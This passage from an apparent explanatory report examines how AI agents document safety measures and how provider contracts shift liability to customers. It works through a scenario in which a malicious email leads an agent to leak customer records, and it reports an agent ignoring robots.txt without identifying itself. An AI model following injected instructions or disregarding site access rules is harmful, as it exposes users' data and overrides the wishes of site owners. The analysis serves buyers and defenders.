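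The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields on safety and social impact, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%.

| What the researchers looked for | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Results of the maker's own safety tests | None found for 25 |
| Safety tests by a third party | No information for 23, documented for 3 |
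| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | Documented for 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | Documented for 7 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions | Provided by 10 |
| A programme for reporting vulnerabilities | Run by 18 |

Most published tests cover the model, not the finished agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents have formal safety documents of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A test of the model alone would not show the retailer what happens when the model can also open customer records and send email.

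The figures on stop controls are more encouraging, but Staufer and colleagues name four products that can run by themselves and have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A shop that had to shut down its order tracking to stop one bad refund might wait too long to act.

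### What a missing disclosure means

An empty field does not show that a safeguard is missing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could not find public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Companies may have good reasons to keep test results private, such as to avoid helping attackers. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that a security firm had tried to break into Breeze, but did not disclose the method or the results.

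The survey also left out features of the underlying models. An agent built on a well-tested model could therefore have an empty entry for safety tests, even if its buyer could read the model provider's results. The researchers did not test any of the documented safeguards, so some may not work.

So the survey shows how little a buyer can check before talking to the seller, but not how many agents are unsafe. The lack of public information matters most for small customers who cannot negotiate access to private documents. CoSAI's list of evidence to request would help only if the seller agreed to provide the evidence.

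### Many agents on a few models

Almost all the agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese developers, who use their own models. Relying on so few models makes testing easier, because evaluators can focus on a handful of them, but a fault in one model can affect many agents at once.

Nine of the business platforms let customers choose among model providers. HubSpot chooses the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. The choice can matter a lot, because some models attacked outsiders far more often than others in AISI's simulated hacking challenges. A customer whose platform picks the model cannot act on such results and may not know which model it is using.

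Staufer and colleagues call an agent built on such a platform a joint product that neither company fully controls. The platform company cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. In the retailer's case, a contract has to settle who bears the consequences.

### What the model providers' terms require

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, supplement a main agreement that took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, gives that date in *OpenAI Business Terms*. The main agreement's clauses on outputs and security appear in both OpenAI's May 2025 version and its edition for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* showed no version date in November 2026, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives 17 June 2025 as the effective date.

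| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model's outputs? | The customer | The customer, who also decides when a person should review them |
| Who is responsible for what an agent does? | The customer, who must also supervise it | The customer, through a general clause on account activity |
| Who bears the risk of outside tools? | The customer | The customer; Anthropic "is not responsible for them" |
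| What does the provider promise on security? | To follow its own list of security measures and share an audit report | To protect customers' content with at least reasonable care |
| Which outside claims will the provider cover? | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| What is the usual limit on damages? | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |

OpenAI has a clause for its agent features that makes customers "responsible for actions [the features] take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review the agent's actions and communications, with as much oversight as the task and its possible consequences require. The standard is sensible, but reviewing is the difficult part, as the experiment with Anthropic's hired testers showed.

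OpenAI also warns customers not to add an outside app unless they "know and trust" it and have read its terms. OpenAI may review these apps but does not have to, and it does not verify them. The retailer is no better able to examine a connector's code, so it would probably rely on the connector company's reputation.

The security promises mostly concern the provider's own systems. OpenAI's measures include controls on how its staff log in and how it approves access to customers' data. These protect the retailer against a break-in at OpenAI, but they would not have stopped the poisoned email, which reached the model through the retailer's own mailbox.

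OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation. If the documentation describes a control that does not work, the retailer might have a claim, so it should read the documentation before signing. Anthropic provides its services "as is", without a similar promise.

Beta services come with even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability for a beta service at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI excludes all liability for beta services and warns that they have not had the same security measures and audits as its other services. Buyers should therefore check whether the agent feature they want is still in beta.

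### What sellers of finished agents require

A retailer that doesn't want to build an agent could buy Fin, a customer-support agent from the software company Intercom. Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* say that its AI products run on other companies' language models, its own technology or both.

Intercom's guide for customers' legal and security teams makes the customer responsible for testing Fin before it goes live and for its content and instructions, even when the instructions come from an Intercom template or an AI. It is fair to hold a shop responsible for its refund policy, which Intercom cannot know, but harder to defend doing so for a template, which Intercom wrote and can correct for every customer at once.

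Intercom also argues that the customer is best placed to judge whether a use is appropriate, given the customer's legal and industry obligations. The customer does know those obligations best, but the judgement also depends on how the model behaves, which the customer's own tests can only partly reveal.

A 2025 Salesforce policy similarly makes customers responsible for deciding whether their use of the company's AI is safe. It also generally requires them to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system, such as an Agentforce agent. The second duty is much easier to meet because customers only have to display a notice.

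Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information*, published on 22 May 2026, also requires customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many customers can meet this requirement by switching it on in Salesforce's own products.

### Who would pay for the retailer's leak

Suppose the retailer pays its model provider $300 a month. After the two hundred records leak, it spends $10,000 on lawyers and investigators and pays each affected customer $250, which brings its costs to $60,000. The provider's liability would normally stop at twelve months' fees, or $3,600. To recover even that, the retailer would have to show that the provider had broken a promise, and neither provider promises that its model will never follow instructions in a malicious email.

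The providers' indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from certain legal claims, would not help either. They cover intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims, but a customer whose address leaked has a privacy claim. Even the intellectual property cover is limited for agents, because both providers exclude some claims that arise from combining their services with other companies' products, as most agents do.

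The retailer may even have to protect the provider. If the two hundred customers sued Anthropic, its terms would require the retailer to defend Anthropic against claims related to inputs the retailer supplied. The poisoned email is arguably such an input, because the retailer's agent submitted it to the model. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires OpenAI's customers to cover claims related to applications they have built. The limit on damages does not apply to these obligations, so in this case the retailer could owe far more than the provider.

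OpenAI's contract terms for US government buyers leave out the requirement that customers indemnify OpenAI, probably because federal law restricts agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. Private customers are unlikely to get the same concession.

The limit on damages is still defensible, because a provider that earns $3,600 a year from a shop cannot reasonably insure everything the shop might connect to the model. Without a limit, it would have to charge more or refuse risky customers. But that reasoning does not justify capping damages at twelve months' fees when the provider itself is careless with security. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits if OpenAI breaks its security promises, but only up to the usual limit unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

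These terms do not override people's rights under data protection or product liability law. They mainly determine which company bears the cost.

### When vendors reject a report

Contracts that make customers responsible for an agent's actions may also make it easier for vendors to dismiss reports of attacks. Security Boulevard published a complaint from someone whose company had reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. Some of the flaws let outsiders steal data or plant false memories. Almost all the vendors replied that they were responsible only for the model's security, and treated prompt injection, browser flaws and user error as outside their programmes. They often called such attacks "social engineering", which means tricking a person.

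The complaint names no vendor and describes no individual report, so outsiders cannot check whether the refusals were reasonable. The writer's company also has an interest in having its findings accepted. Some vendors do accept such reports, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity argues that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. The company uses this argument to justify ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors are asked not to access. Amazon objected that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent, and sued the company.

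This dispute was about access to websites rather than a rejected vulnerability report, but the reasoning is similar. If an agent acts as its user's assistant, the vendor can say that conduct website owners dislike is the product working as intended. The comparison with a human assistant is weak on identification, because a shop can usually ask a person who they work for.

Vendors can reasonably reject some security reports. Every language model can be fooled, so a new wording that fools one may not reveal anything the vendor can fix separately. But the reply that a problem lies outside the model is much less convincing when the vendor also makes the harness, as Microsoft does for Copilot. A contract that makes the customer pay for damage is no reason to leave a flaw in place, since the vendor can fix it without accepting liability.

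### Does the customer know enough to do its part?

The contracts assume that customers can make informed decisions about their agents. The information they would need is often hard to find:

| Customer's duty | What it needs to know | What it can often find |
|---|---|---|
| Decide when a person must review outputs | How often the agent makes serious mistakes | No safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents |
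| Set suitable limits | Whether the agent's access can be narrowed | Limits on tools documented for only 8 agents |
| Review the agent's actions | What the agent did, step by step | Detailed records from 10 agents |
| Connect only trusted tools | How secure each tool is | The tool maker's own claims |
| Test the agent before use | When the model or harness changes | Notice of some changes |

The figures cover only public information, so a paying customer may get more. OpenAI, for example, gives customers its latest independent audit report up to once a year if they ask in writing. The report is confidential, which is another reason an empty field in a public survey may be misleading. But the report covers OpenAI's security controls, not the retailer's agent.

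The retailer can also run its own tests by sending the agent fake complaints, checking the refunds and trying to make it reveal a test customer's records. These tests would be more useful than most documents, but their results can become outdated when a supplier changes the model.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires notice by email if an update "materially reduces" what its services can do. An update that makes a model more capable can also change what an agent does, as happened with Clinton's incident agent, but it would not trigger that clause. The retailer would need a separate promise of notice before any model change, with enough time to repeat its tests.

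Customers also have to report problems to their providers. Anthropic requires them to notify it promptly if they believe someone has compromised their account. For certain models, a clause lets Anthropic keep customers' inputs and outputs and review them for safety, which could help it spot an attack the retailer had missed. But the clause doesn't require Anthropic to tell the retailer what it finds.
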